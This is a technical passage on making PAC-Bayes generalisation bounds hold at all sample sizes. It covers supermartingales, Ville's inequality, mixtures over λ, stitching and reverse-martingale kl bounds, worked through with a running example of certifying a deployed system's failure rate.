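Here λ multiplies the difference for a single case, as in the Bernstein bound, so it equals Catoni's λ divided by n. Given the past, Zᵢ(θ) has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that each factor has expected value at most 1. Multiplying by one more factor therefore cannot raise the expected value, so Nₜ(θ) is a nonnegative supermartingale.

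Let R̄ₜ(ρ) be the average conditional risk over the first t cases, and rₜ(ρ) the empirical risk, both averaged over the posterior. Putting Nₜ(θ) into the master theorem and dividing by λt gives

R̄ₜ(ρ) ≤ rₜ(ρ) + λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt),

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all times and all posteriors at once. At t = n, this is exactly Catoni's fixed-time bound. The statements about all other times come at no extra cost, because the fixed-time proof had already built the supermartingale and then looked at it only once.

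In the running example, the best λ for 10,000 observations is 0.08. The table shows the certified failure rates if the operator keeps this value throughout.

| Observations | One look, planned in advance | Ville's inequality, λ = 0.08 throughout | Union bound, a look after every observation without end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.0% |
| 10,000 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.6% |
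| 20,000 | 3.4% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.6% | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Between 5,000 and 20,000 observations, the time-uniform certificate is at most 0.2 points above one planned for that exact sample size. At 1,000 observations, it is worse than even the crude union bound, which can use a different λ at every look. With a constant λ, the certificate never falls below the observed rate plus λ/8, here 3.0%. To get below that floor, the operator has to vary λ or combine several values.

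The same replacement works for the Bernstein bound for martingales. If λ is fixed, Theorem 7 of Seldin and colleagues holds at all times simultaneously with no change to its formula.

### What the bound limits when cases are dependent

As with the fixed-time martingale bounds, the derivation only requires each new factor to have an expected value of at most 1 given what happened before, so the cases don't have to be independent.

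The certificate again limits the average conditional risk, R̄ₜ(ρ), which is now a running average over the first 1,000 cases at 1,000 observations and over the first 10,000 at 10,000. If the conditional risk changes, these averages are different quantities, and the theorem guarantees that the limits on all of them hold simultaneously. If the data drift, a long stretch of easy early cases can keep the average low while recent cases get harder. If the risk is constant and the posterior fixed, every certificate limits the same number, so the operator may quote the lowest limit issued so far.

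The loss function may also change from case to case, provided each loss function is predictable, meaning that it depends only on earlier data. The record can contain more than past cases and outcomes. For example, an operator could add the server load, and the conditional risk would then be the risk given that load as well.

Chugg and colleagues warn that a bound that doesn't assume independent data needs an assumption about the losses instead. Each loss must satisfy the chosen inequality given every possible past. Failure scores, which are always 0 or 1, do so automatically. For a loss such as the financial cost of a failure, this can be a strong assumption, and the bound may be meaningless if the costs are erratic enough.

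### Other losses and other supermartingales

Steven Howard, Aaditya Ramdas and co-authors had laid the groundwork in 2020. They showed that many standard concentration inequalities contain a hidden supermartingale, and that Ville's inequality makes them time-uniform at no loss. Their general form uses a sum Sₜ that we want to limit, a nonnegative process Vₜ that measures how much variation has accumulated, and a function ψ. The pair (Sₜ, Vₜ) is a sub-ψ process if, for every λ in some range starting at zero,

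exp(λSₜ − ψ(λ)Vₜ)

never exceeds a supermartingale that starts at 1 or less. In the time-uniform Catoni bound, Sₜ is the sum of the Zᵢ(θ), ψ(λ) is λ²/8 and Vₜ is t. The sum alone would not work, because exp(λSₜ) tends to grow when Sₜ is a martingale. The term ψ(λ)Vₜ has to cancel that growth.

Chugg and colleagues apply their recipe to a range of such processes. In each one, every case adds λZᵢ(θ) to the exponent and subtracts a deduction that depends on what the user is willing to assume. The table lists the main ones for a constant λ. Its last column gives the average deduction for small λ and failure scores with a steady conditional risk of 2%.

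| Assumption about each loss, given the past | Deduction per case | At a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | λ²/8 | 0.125λ² |
| Sub-Gaussian: exponential moments no larger than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ | λ²σ²/2 | 0.125λ² with σ = 1/2 |
| Bernstein condition: variance at most σ², higher moments limited through a constant c | λ²σ²/(2(1 − cλ)), for λ below 1/c | 0.010λ² |
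| Between 0 and 1, conditional variance known or limited | (e − 2)λ² × conditional variance | 0.014λ² |
| Between 0 and 1, using observed losses only | (−log(1 − λ) − λ) × squared loss, for λ below 1 | 0.010λ² |
| Nonnegative, with a finite second moment | (λ²/2) × conditional mean of the squared loss | 0.010λ² |
| Finite second moment | (λ²/6) × (Zᵢ² + 2 × conditional variance) | 0.010λ² |

For rare failures, the deductions in the last five rows are nine to thirteen times smaller than the one based on the range. Most of them depend on a variance or second moment that the operator cannot observe and has to bound separately. The exception uses only observed losses and comes from an inequality that Zakaria Mhammedi and co-authors proved in 2019.

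The process in the last row goes back to Bernard Bercu and Abderrahmen Touati in 2008. It needs no upper limit on the loss, and its proof is short. For every real number x,

exp(x − x²/6) ≤ 1 + x + x²/3.

If we set x = λZᵢ(θ) and take the expected value given the past, the middle term becomes zero, leaving 1 plus λ²/3 times the conditional variance. This is at most the exponential of the variance term, so subtracting that term in the exponent makes the expected value at most 1. The earlier Bernstein proof required x ≤ 1, and therefore bounded losses, because its elementary inequality fails for larger x.

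Maxime Haddouche and Benjamin Guedj applied Ville's inequality to this process in *PAC-Bayes generalisation bounds for heavy-tailed losses through supermartingales* (2022) and obtained time-uniform bounds for unbounded losses. Chugg and colleagues obtained such bounds at about the same time, and they recover Haddouche and Guedj's results as special cases with slightly better constants. Haddouche and Guedj also gave the time-uniform Catoni bound for bounded losses. For independent cases with loss ℓ(θ), the heavy-tailed bound in the form given by Chugg and colleagues contains the term (λ/3)E[ℓ(θ)²], averaged over the posterior, so computing the bound requires an upper limit on the second moment.

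Losses with infinite variance are harder still. Suitable supermartingales exist for some of them, but Chugg and colleagues found that these supermartingales do not lead to a closed formula for the risk, and left finding a usable PAC-Bayes bound as an open problem.

### Does every such bound need a martingale?

Ramdas, Johannes Ruf, Martin Larsson and Wouter Koolen concluded in 2020 that, for sequential inference in general, every admissible anytime-valid method must rest on nonnegative martingales. A method is admissible if no other method improves on it across the board. An entirely different kind of method is therefore unlikely to give tighter certificates.

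Suppose that, under a given data-generating process, a procedure issues certificates over time and has probability ε of ever issuing a false one, where ε is positive and at most δ. After each case, we compute the probability, given the record so far, that the procedure has issued or will issue a false certificate, and divide it by ε. The result starts at 1 and is a nonnegative martingale, because the current probability of an event is the expected value of its probability after the next case. Once a false certificate appears, the probability becomes 1 and the martingale reaches 1/ε, which is at least 1/δ. Ville's inequality, which says that the martingale ever reaches 1/δ with probability at most δ, therefore covers every failure of any such procedure.

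This argument also covers methods that do not mention martingales, including the union bound. However, it does not help construct a certificate, because the martingale is different for each possible data-generating process, and computing it requires knowing that process. A practical method needs one formula that works for every process. The supermartingales in the table provide this by replacing unknown exponential moments with upper bounds. A better bound would have to come from a better choice of supermartingale.

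### How much each step gives away

Balsubramani (2026), in *Information on trajectories*, replaces several of these inequalities with exact equations, which show where a bound is loose. For a nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 and eventually dies away to zero, the probability of ever reaching a level x ≥ 1 is

(1/x) × (1 − E[J]),

where J is the overshoot, the amount by which the process exceeds x when it first crosses, counted as zero if it never does. Ville's inequality drops the overshoot. It is exact for a process that always lands precisely on x, as one with continuous paths does.

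The bettor who repeatedly stakes a tenth of their money on a failure, at fair odds for a 2% failure rate, can overshoot £20 by a lot. A winning bet multiplies their money by 5.9, so it can take them from just under £20 to almost £118. Adding up the possible sequences of wins and losses gives a probability of about 2.9% of ever reaching £20, compared with Ville's limit of 5%. When the bettor first reaches or passes £20, they have about £35 on average.

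Ville's inequality is looser for supermartingales than for martingales. Balsubramani cites a parallel result by Victor de la Peña and Michael Klass, who split this looseness into three parts: the overshoot, the expected value lost before the crossing, and the value left on paths that never cross. In the time-uniform Catoni bound, the loss before the crossing is by far the largest part when failures are rare. For a single predictor with a true failure rate of 2% and λ = 0.08, the expected value of Nₜ(θ) falls by 0.07% with each case, and after 10,000 cases it is 0.0006 instead of 1. Applying Ville's inequality to a better-fitting martingale shows that Nₜ(θ) has a probability of less than 10⁻²⁶ of ever reaching 20. Most of the gap between the 4.0% certificate and the 2% failure rate therefore comes from Hoeffding's inequality, and almost none comes from requiring the bound to hold at every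 time.

The two sources of looseness are closer in size when failures are more common. Balsubramani computed bands for a stream of 0-or-1 outcomes with a true mean of 15% and δ = 0.05. Requiring the band to hold at every time instead of at one accounted for 21% of its width at 100 observations and 28% at 1,000. Using only the range of the outcomes accounted for 34% at 100 observations and 31% at 1,000.

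The change of measure also has an exact form. For a given posterior ρ, the gap in the Donsker–Varadhan step is KL(ρ‖ρ*), where ρ* is the posterior proportional to π(θ)Nₜ(θ). This posterior puts the most weight on predictors whose bettors have done best, and the gap is zero for a developer who uses it. For any other posterior, the shared fund can reach 1/δ without that posterior's certificate being false, so the certificate's true failure probability can be below the bound from Ville's inequality. The master theorem covers all posteriors together, including ρ*, so the step is exact for that joint statement.

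A badly placed prior makes the certificate uninformative whichever of these equations is used. In an experiment with a large neural network, Balsubramani changed only the prior, keeping the data, classifier and martingale the same. An uninformed prior gave an anytime-valid but uninformative certificate, while a prior centred on the pretrained weights gave a tight one.

A stopping rule can use only the record so far, but someone looking back over a deployment could pick the moment when the bettor's money peaked. Ville's inequality and every certificate derived from it still hold at that moment, because the inequality covers the whole history. The expected amount of money, however, is guaranteed to be at most £1 only at stopping times. In Balsubramani's example with normally distributed data, the expected peak so far passed £20 by step 197. For a martingale that converges to zero, the expected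 all-time peak is infinite. An operator may therefore choose in hindsight which certificate to publish, but cannot treat the peak as the result of a fair bet and use it as the opening stake of a new test.

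## How is the bound made to tighten as data accumulate?

The time-uniform Catoni bound puts the certificate above the observed failure rate by a margin of

λ/8 + (KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/(λt).

The second term falls as data arrive, but the first does not depend on t. With λ = 0.08, the value tuned to 10,000 observations in the running example, the margin therefore never drops below one percentage point. At 100,000 observations the margin is 1.1 points, compared with 0.63 points for a bound tuned to that sample size.

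The best λ falls like 1/√t, from 0.25 at 1,000 observations to 0.025 at 100,000. An operator cannot simply recompute λ at every check of the bound, because Ville's inequality applies to one supermartingale followed through time. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (2026) stresses that a collection of constructions, each valid only at its own time, does not meet this requirement. The law of the iterated logarithm also rules out recomputing λ in this way.

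### Letting λ fall from case to case

One remedy is to give each case its own value λᵢ. The supermartingale argument still works if the λᵢ are predictable, since each new factor still has an expected value of at most 1 given the past. The master theorem then gives, for all times and posteriors at once,

Σλᵢ Rᵢ(ρ) ≤ Σλᵢ ℓᵢ(ρ) + Σλᵢ²/8 + KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ).

If the conditional risk is constant, we can take it out of the sum on the left and divide by Σλᵢ. The certificate is then a weighted average of the observed losses plus a margin of

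(Σλᵢ²/8 + KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/Σλᵢ.

With λᵢ = c/√i, the denominator grows like 2c√t and Σλᵢ² only like c² log t, so the margin shrinks to zero. In the running example, the best c for 10,000 observations is about 2.6, which gives a margin of 3.2 points. Chugg and colleagues give a schedule that falls like 1/√(t log t). For a fixed c, the margin under their schedule eventually shrinks faster than under c/√i, but at 10,000 observations it is about 5 points even with the best c.

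This method assumes that the conditional risk stays constant. If the risk changes, the inequality still holds, but it bounds a weighted average in which early cases count most. With λᵢ = c/√i, the first case has a hundred times the weight of the 10,000th, and the first quarter of the cases has half the total weight. Suppose a system's failure probability is 1% in the first half of a deployment and 3% in the second. The weighted average is then 1.6%, below the plain average of 2%. Chugg and colleagues therefore keep λ constant within each bound when the risk may change, and combine several bounds.

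### Mixing over λ

The operator can use many values of λ at once. Each predictor's bettor splits the £1 among several accounts and bets from each one indefinitely with its own constant λ. As long as the split does not depend on the data, the total is still a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, for the same reason that the average over the prior is such a supermartingale. Statisticians call this the method of mixtures, and Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins used it in the 1960s to derive bounds that hold at all times.

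A normal distribution for λ gives a closed formula. Suppose that, given the past, the loss on case i is sub-Gaussian with parameter σᵢ, which is 1/2 for failure scores. For each λ, positive or negative,

exp(λMₜ(θ) − λ²Σσᵢ²/2)

is a nonnegative supermartingale, where Mₜ(θ) is again the sum of the differences between conditional risk and loss. Now let λ have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance β, and write s = 1 + βΣσᵢ². Completing the square in the exponent and integrating over λ gives

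(1/√s) · exp(βMₜ(θ)²/(2s)).

We put the logarithm of this into the master theorem:

βE_ρ[Mₜ(θ)²]/(2s) − log √s ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ).

The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so

Mₜ(ρ) ≤ √((2s/β)(KL(ρ‖π) + log(√s/δ))).

Dividing by t gives the margin. Because each account keeps its λ constant, the bound applies to the unweighted average conditional risk, even if the conditional risk changes over time.

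Chugg and colleagues print their version of this bound with s/β where the derivation gives 2s/β. The smaller constant cannot be right, as the case of a single predictor shows. The KL divergence is then zero. If Mₜ is normally distributed with variance Σσᵢ², δ is one in a million and βΣσᵢ² = 10, the printed formula puts the limit at about 4.2 standard deviations. A normal variable exceeds that limit with probability more than ten times δ. The factor of 2 appears in an intermediate formula of their proof but is later dropped. With it restored, the bound for a single predictor agrees exactly with the normal mixture boundary of Howard and colleagues.

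With β = 4(n − 1)/n and losses between 0 and 1, the corrected bound has a margin at time n of √((KL(ρ‖π) + log(√n/δ))/(2(n − 1))). McAllester's fixed-time bound, in the form that Chugg and colleagues quote, is the same except that it has n in place of √n, so the corrected bound is tighter.

In the running example, the best β for 10,000 observations is 0.0076, which gives a margin of 2.2 points, against 2.0 for a single planned look. The operator has to fix β before seeing the data, but a poor guess widens the margin only slightly if it errs towards a small sample size. With β = 0.076, the best value for 1,000 observations, the margin at 10,000 is 2.3 points. Howard and colleagues give similar advice for a single martingale. At the 5% level, their boundary is about 3.0 standard deviations at the time for which it is tuned, and only 3.6 at a hundred times that.

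The slow loss comes from the term log √s, which adds about 1.15 nats for each tenfold increase in data. The best λ shrinks like 1/√t, and a normal distribution spreads its weight almost evenly near zero. The share of the money in accounts with nearly the best λ therefore shrinks like 1/√t, and offsetting this takes ½ log t nats. Howard and colleagues prove that any mixture whose density is continuous and positive around zero has this growth rate. Slower growth requires a density that rises to infinity at zero, or a different construction.

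### Stitching

Stitching divides the observations into geometrically growing periods and uses a separate λ for each. For example, the operator could tune one bound to the period from 1,000 to 2,000 observations, another to 2,000–4,000, and so on. We can give period k = 0, 1, 2, … the share δ/((k + 1)(k + 2)) of the failure probability. These shares add up to δ, so by the union bound all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

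Dividing δ among the periods adds a penalty of log((k + 1)(k + 2)) nats in period k. The penalty is 0.7 nats in the first period, 3.0 in the period containing 10,000 observations and 4.0 in the one containing 100,000. The number of periods grows like log t, so the penalty grows like 2 log log t, compared with 2 log t when δ is divided among individual looks. Ville's inequality covers all the looks within a period, so the union bound only has to cover the periods.

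Within a period, λ is best at only one sample size. Howard and colleagues tune it to the geometric mean of the endpoints. With periods that double in length, the margin is then at most 1.5% wider than with the ideal λ for the same share of δ. If each period were ten times as long as the one before, there would be fewer shares, but the margin could be 17% wider at the ends. For a single martingale whose steps are sub-Gaussian with parameter 1, their smoothed version with doubling periods gives

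Mₜ ≤ 1.7√(t(log log(2t) + 0.72 log(5.2/δ)))

for all t ≥ 1 at once, with probability at least 1 − δ.

A PAC-Bayes version also needs a guess at the KL divergence, because the best λ in every period depends on it. In the running example, if the developer plans for 5 nats and the posterior turns out to be 20 nats from the prior, the margin at 10,000 observations is about 12% wider than with a correct guess. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2024) optimises λ by dividing up the space of possible events instead of using a grid of values, and extends the bounds to all times.

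The table compares the running example's margins in percentage points. The stitched bound uses the doubling periods and shares described above, and a correct guess of 5 nats.

| Observations | One planned look, best λ | λ = 0.08 throughout | λᵢ falling like 1/√i (constant risk only) | Normal mixture tuned to 10,000 | Normal mixture tuned to 1,000 | Stitching from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
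| 1,000 | 6.3 | 11.0 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The stitched bound has the better growth rate, but the normal mixture is still tighter at a million observations. Howard and colleagues found the same for single martingales, where the normal mixture stayed tighter over about three orders of magnitude. They point out that online experiments often run for at least a week and very rarely for more than a hundred weeks, so the long-run growth rate hardly matters. They recommend the stitched bound only to users who need a simple closed formula.

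Mixing and stitching are closely related. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) describes several earlier mixtures as weighted union bounds over time intervals of almost exponentially growing length. Suppose a share w_k of the money goes into an account with the λ for period k. Stitching requires each account to stay below 1/δ, while a mixture requires their total to stay below 1/δ. The total is at least as large as any one account, so the mixture bound implies every stitched bound and is never looser, though the operator has to solve for it numerically.

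*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (2025) uses values of λ that halve at each step and gives the jth value a weight proportional to 1/(j + 1)². Since the best λ falls like 1/√t, each halving corresponds to a fourfold increase in the sample size. The penalty again grows like log log t.

### Balsubramani's theorem

The margins above depend only on the range of the losses. Balsubramani (2015), in *PAC-Bayes Iterated Logarithm Bounds for Martingale Mixtures*, used a mixture over λ to obtain a Bernstein bound that holds at all times, with a margin that depends on the variance. In the fixed-time Bernstein bound, the best λ is proportional to |Mₜ(ρ)|/Vₜ(ρ), where Vₜ(ρ) is the cumulative conditional variance. This ratio depends on the posterior, which is why Seldin and colleagues needed a grid over λ. In a bound that holds at all times, it also depends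 on when the operator stops. Balsubramani's main observation was that drawing λ at random handles both dependences.

The method comes from his earlier work on single martingales, Balsubramani (2014), in *Sharp Finite-Time Iterated-Logarithm Martingale Concentration*. It draws λ from the density

1/(|λ| log²(1/|λ|)) for |λ| ≤ e⁻²,

which rises to infinity at zero. The total weight on values of |λ| between e⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ and e⁻ᵏ is 2/(k(k + 1)), for k = 2, 3, and so on. Each step in k multiplies the variance for which λ is suited by e², or about 7.4. Using the weight near the best λ therefore takes roughly 2 log k nats, which grows like 2 log log Vₜ(ρ). The shares resemble those in stitching, but the density has no boundaries between periods.

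The theorem covers martingales whose steps are at most e² in size. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors ρ and all times after Vₜ(ρ) has reached a starting threshold,

|Mₜ(ρ)| ≤ √(6(e − 2)Vₜ(ρ)(2 log log(4.73(e − 2)Vₜ(ρ)/|Mₜ(ρ)|) + log(2/δ) + KL(ρ‖π))).

Balsubramani prints 3 where this formula has 4.73, but the steps of his proof give 4.73. The difference is negligible in practice. Since |Mₜ(ρ)| appears on both sides, a user can solve for it numerically, or replace it with 1 on the right-hand side whenever it is at least 1.

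The theorem gives a bound only once Vₜ(ρ) ≥ 189(log(4/δ) + KL(ρ‖π)). In the running example, with a variance of 0.0196 per case, this would take about 90,000 observations. Failure scores have steps of at most 1 in size, so we can multiply the whole martingale by e² before applying the theorem. This multiplies the variance by e⁴ and brings the start forward to about 1,700 observations. The only drawback is an extra factor of e² inside the double logarithm.

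At 10,000 observations, with the cumulative variance of 196 again treated as known, the margin is 0.98 points, compared with 0.70 for the fixed-time Bernstein bound with the ideal λ and 1.24 for the version in which Seldin and colleagues divided δ among all sample sizes. Balsubramani also considers it a very significant advantage that his bound contains log log Vₜ where the grid bound has log log t. These two terms differ by only about half a nat in the running example, so the improvement comes mainly from replacing the union bound over times.

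The bound's leading constant is not the best possible. For a fair coin, the bound is eventually √3 times the limit in the law of the iterated logarithm, though Balsubramani notes that a modified proof brings this factor as close to 1 as desired at large t.

### Repairing the proof

The printed proof of the PAC-Bayes theorem has a gap. It shows that, for any stopping time τ, any suitable λ and each fixed posterior ρ,

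E[exp(λM_τ(ρ) − (e − 2)λ²V_τ(ρ) − KL(ρ‖π))] ≤ 1.

It then takes τ to be the first time at which some posterior violates the theorem, and applies this inequality to that posterior. But the choice of posterior depends on the data, and a bound on the expected value for each fixed posterior does not automatically apply to one picked after the outcomes are known.

An inequality from earlier in the same proof closes the gap. By the Donsker–Varadhan identity, for every data set and every posterior,

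exp(λM_τ(ρ) − (e − 2)λ²V_τ(ρ) − KL(ρ‖π)) ≤ E_π[exp(λM_τ(θ) − (e − 2)λ²V_τ(θ))].

The right-hand side does not contain ρ. We can therefore take the supremum over posteriors on the left before taking the expected value over the data:

E[sup_ρ exp(λM_τ(ρ) − (e − 2)λ²V_τ(ρ) − KL(ρ‖π))] ≤ 1.

Because the supremum is inside the expectation, the limit holds for any posterior, including one that depends on the data. It still holds after averaging over λ, since the supremum of an average is at most the average of the suprema.

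The rest of the proof applies Markov's inequality twice. The first application shows that, except with probability δ/2, |Mₜ(ρ)|/Vₜ(ρ) stays small enough for the best λ to lie within the range of the density. When the best λ is in that range, any violation of the theorem makes the λ-average inside the supremum larger than 2.6/δ, and the second application shows that this happens with probability at most 0.39δ. The two probabilities add up to less than δ, so the theorem holds with the constant 4.73.

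## Can the sharper bounds for rare failures be made to hold at all times?

For rare failures, the kl bound is among the tightest fixed-time bounds. It can be made to hold at all times by adding a few nats, if the cases are independent draws from one source and the loss function never changes. The proof needs a new kind of process because the exponential behind the kl bound is not a supermartingale.

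### Why the kl form is tighter

John Langford and Matthias Seeger introduced the kl bound in 2001. The version that Seldin and colleagues proved for martingales contains log((n + 1)/δ). The n + 1 comes from a sum over k = 0, …, n of the probability of exactly k failures in n trials when the failure rate is k/n. Their proof bounds each of these probabilities by 1, though most are far smaller. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, showed that the exact sum, ξ(n), lies between √n and 2√n. At n = 10,000 the sum is about 126, and using it in place of 10,001 reduces the log term by 4.4 nats.

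For independent cases with losses between 0 and 1, the bound is then as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors ρ at once,

kl(r(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log(ξ(n)/δ))/n.

To turn this into a certificate, the operator finds the largest failure rate q for which kl(r(ρ)‖q) is at most the right-hand side. There is no closed formula for q, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error because kl(r(ρ)‖q) increases as q rises above r(ρ).

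In the running example with 10,000 observations, the numerator is 5 + log(126/0.05), or 12.8 nats, so the right-hand side is 0.00128. The largest q that satisfies the bound is 2.8%. Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(q − p)², would instead limit the difference between risk and empirical risk to √(0.00128/2), or 2.5 percentage points, and the certificate would be 4.5%.

Pinsker's inequality is so loose for rare failures because it doesn't account for their low variance. As x rises above p, kl(p‖x) grows at the rate (x − p)/(x(1 − x)). The denominator is the variance of a 0-or-1 outcome with failure rate x. Pinsker's inequality replaces it with its largest possible value, 1/4, but for x between 2% and 2.8% the variance is only about a tenth of that.

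Replacing x(1 − x) with q instead gives kl(p‖q) ≥ (q − p)²/(2q) for p below q. Writing ε for the right-hand side of the kl bound and solving for the risk, we get

R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + ε + √(2r(ρ)ε + ε²).

Omar Rivasplata and co-authors published a bound of this form in 2019. It gives 2.9% in the running example, so an operator who wants an explicit formula gets a bound that is only slightly looser.

The advantage is greatest when the system has not failed at all. The exact inverse is then 1 − exp(−ε), which is 0.13% after 10,000 cases, while Pinsker's inequality gives 2.5%. Li and Long (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* that the exact inverse shrinks like 1/n in this case, and the Pinsker version only like 1/√n.

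Combining the kl bound with PAC-Bayes adds the term log ξ(n). Seldin notes that log(1/δ) is enough for a single predictor fixed in advance, but that the proof of this sharper result does not extend to posteriors.

### Why the supermartingale recipe fails

For failure scores, the kl divergence can be written in terms of the scale parameter λ. After t cases with losses ℓᵢ, for one predictor with risk R and empirical risk rₜ,

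t · kl(rₜ‖R) = the supremum, over all real λ, of Σ(−λℓᵢ − log(1 − R + Re^(−λ))).

When λ is fixed, the exponential of this sum is a product with one factor per case. Each factor has an expected value of exactly 1, so the product is a martingale. The kl bound instead uses the λ that fits best in hindsight, which changes with every new case, so the exponential of t · kl(rₜ‖R) isn't such a product. Its expected value is ξ(t), which grows from 2 at the first case to 2.5 at the second and 2.9 at the third.

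Dividing by ξ(t) keeps the expected value at 1 but does not produce a supermartingale. For a fair coin with heads counted as failures, the ratio is 0.40 after one head in two tosses. It is 0.41 after the third toss whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the expected value after the third toss is higher than the value after the second.

*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) gets round this obstacle by a betting argument. Chugg and colleagues instead reverse the direction of time.

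### An observer who forgets

The reversal relies on exchangeability, which means that reordering the cases does not change the probability of the sequence. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

A reverse filtration is a record of information that shrinks over time. Here, it is the knowledge of a hypothetical observer who knows every future outcome and which outcomes have occurred so far, but not the order in which they occurred. As time passes, outcomes move from the known future into the unordered past, so the observer knows less. Manole and Ramdas (2021), who developed the method that Chugg and colleagues use, call this observer an "amnesic oracle" in *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences*.

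Suppose that two of the first five cases were failures, so the running average is 40%. The observer can work out the expected average after four cases, because exchangeability makes each of the five outcomes equally likely to have come last. The last case was a failure with probability 2/5, which would make the earlier average 25%. Otherwise, the earlier average was 50%. The expected earlier average is therefore 0.4 × 25% + 0.6 × 50% = 40%, the same as the current average. A process with this property is called a reverse martingale.

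We now apply a convex function, kl, to the average. If the true failure rate is 20%, then kl(0.4‖0.2) is 0.105. The expected value one case earlier is larger, at 0.4 × kl(0.25‖0.2) + 0.6 × kl(0.5‖0.2) = 0.137.

The general argument has the same two steps. The average of t losses equals the average of the t "leave-one-out" averages, each of which omits a different case. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of the full average is at most the mean of its values at the leave-one-out averages. Given what the observer knows at time t, that mean is the expected value of the function at time t − 1. The function's value at time t is therefore at most this expectation, which makes it a reverse submartingale.

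The expected value of a reverse submartingale falls as data accumulate. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that reverse submartingales behave somewhat like supermartingales in this respect.

### Ville's inequality in reverse

For a nonnegative reverse submartingale Mₜ, any starting time n and any level u > 0,

P(Mₜ ≥ u for some t ≥ n) ≤ E[Mₙ]/u.

To prove this, we fix a distant time N and move the observer back from N to n, recovering the order of events along the way. At the first time on the way back when the process is at least u, the expected value of Mₙ given what the observer knows is at least the process's current value, and so at least u. Hence E[Mₙ] is at least u times the probability that the process is at least u at some time between n and N. This probability is therefore at most E[Mₙ]/u for every N, and the same bound holds as N goes to infinity.

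Doob's inequality for ordinary submartingales has the same proof. The proof requires a last time but not a first one, and *Positive Semidefinite Matrix Supermartingales* (2024) presents the reverse inequality as Doob's inequality for a process with no first time.

The operator can check the certificate and stop as usual, without knowing future data. We use the reverse filtration only to bound the probability that some certificate is ever false, and that probability does not depend on the filtration used to compute it. Manole and Ramdas prove that this probability is at most δ if and only if the probability of a false certificate is at most δ at every stopping time based on past data.

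### One bound from a chosen time, another for all times

Fix a sample size n. For each predictor θ and each t ≥ n, consider exp(n · kl(rₜ(θ)‖R(θ))). The multiplier n stays the same as t grows, so this is a convex function of the running average and therefore a reverse submartingale. Its expected value at t = n is at most ξ(n). Averaging over the prior, applying the reverse inequality and changing measure as before gives the following bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ n and all posteriors ρ at once,

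kl(rₜ(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log(ξ(n)/δ))/n.

At t = n this is exactly the fixed-time kl bound, so making it valid at all later times does not loosen it there. But the right-hand side does not shrink as data accumulate. If the operator chooses n = 10,000 and the observed failure rate stays at 2%, the certificate is still 2.8% at 100,000 observations. A bound planned for 100,000 observations would give 2.2%.

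Replacing the multiplier n with t would make the bound tighten, but the resulting process, once divided by its expected value, need not be a reverse submartingale. Chugg and colleagues use stitching instead. They apply the bound above at n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, dividing δ among these starting times, and at each moment use the latest one. Let t̄ be the largest power of two that is at most t. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all t ≥ 1 and all posteriors at once,

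kl(rₜ(ρ)‖R(ρ)) ≤ (KL(ρ‖π) + log(ξ(t̄)/δ) + ILₜ)/t̄,

where the iterated-logarithm term ILₜ is about 2 log log₂(2t) + 0.5. Both bounds come from their Corollary 5.3, which is slightly stronger because it limits the posterior average of kl(rₜ(θ)‖R(θ)), and by convexity this average is at least kl(rₜ(ρ)‖R(ρ)).

In the running example at 10,000 observations, t̄ is 8,192, the iterated-logarithm term is 5.8 nats, and the certificate is 3.1%. Most of the increase from 2.8% comes from the iterated-logarithm term, and the rest comes from the lagged sample size. The lag matters more just before the next power of two. The certificate is still 3.1% at 16,383 observations, then drops to about 2.7% at 16,384.

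Placing the starting times closer together reduces the lag but divides δ among more of them. If each starting time is 1.1 times the previous one, the certificate is 2.9% at 16,383 observations and remains 3.1% at 10,000. Chugg and colleagues leave the spacing to the user.

The same method works for some quantities that are not functions of the average loss, such as the usual unbiased estimate of a variance, which averages half the squared difference over all pairs of losses. Averaging the estimate's leave-one-out versions gives the same number, so it is a reverse martingale. Chugg and colleagues use this to bound the unknown variance at all times, for use in a Bernstein bound. This is useful mainly for graded losses, because the variance of a failure score is already determined by its mean.

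### A conversion that works for any fixed-time bound

In *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, Borja Rodríguez-Gálvez, Ragnar Thobaben and Mikael Skoglund show that the union bound extends any fixed-time bound to all times. Their Theorem 16 requires only that the bound hold at each sample size n for every choice of confidence parameter. The extended bound uses 6δ/(π²n²) in place of δ at sample size n. These values add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6.

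Making a bound that contains log(1/δ) hold at all times in this way adds exactly 2 log(πn/√6) nats to that term, or 18.9 nats at 10,000 observations. The method is essentially the earlier union bound for open-ended looks, and the three authors call the result "folklore". They mention that shares of δ/(n log²(6n)) are better, and these add 14.0 nats at 10,000 observations.

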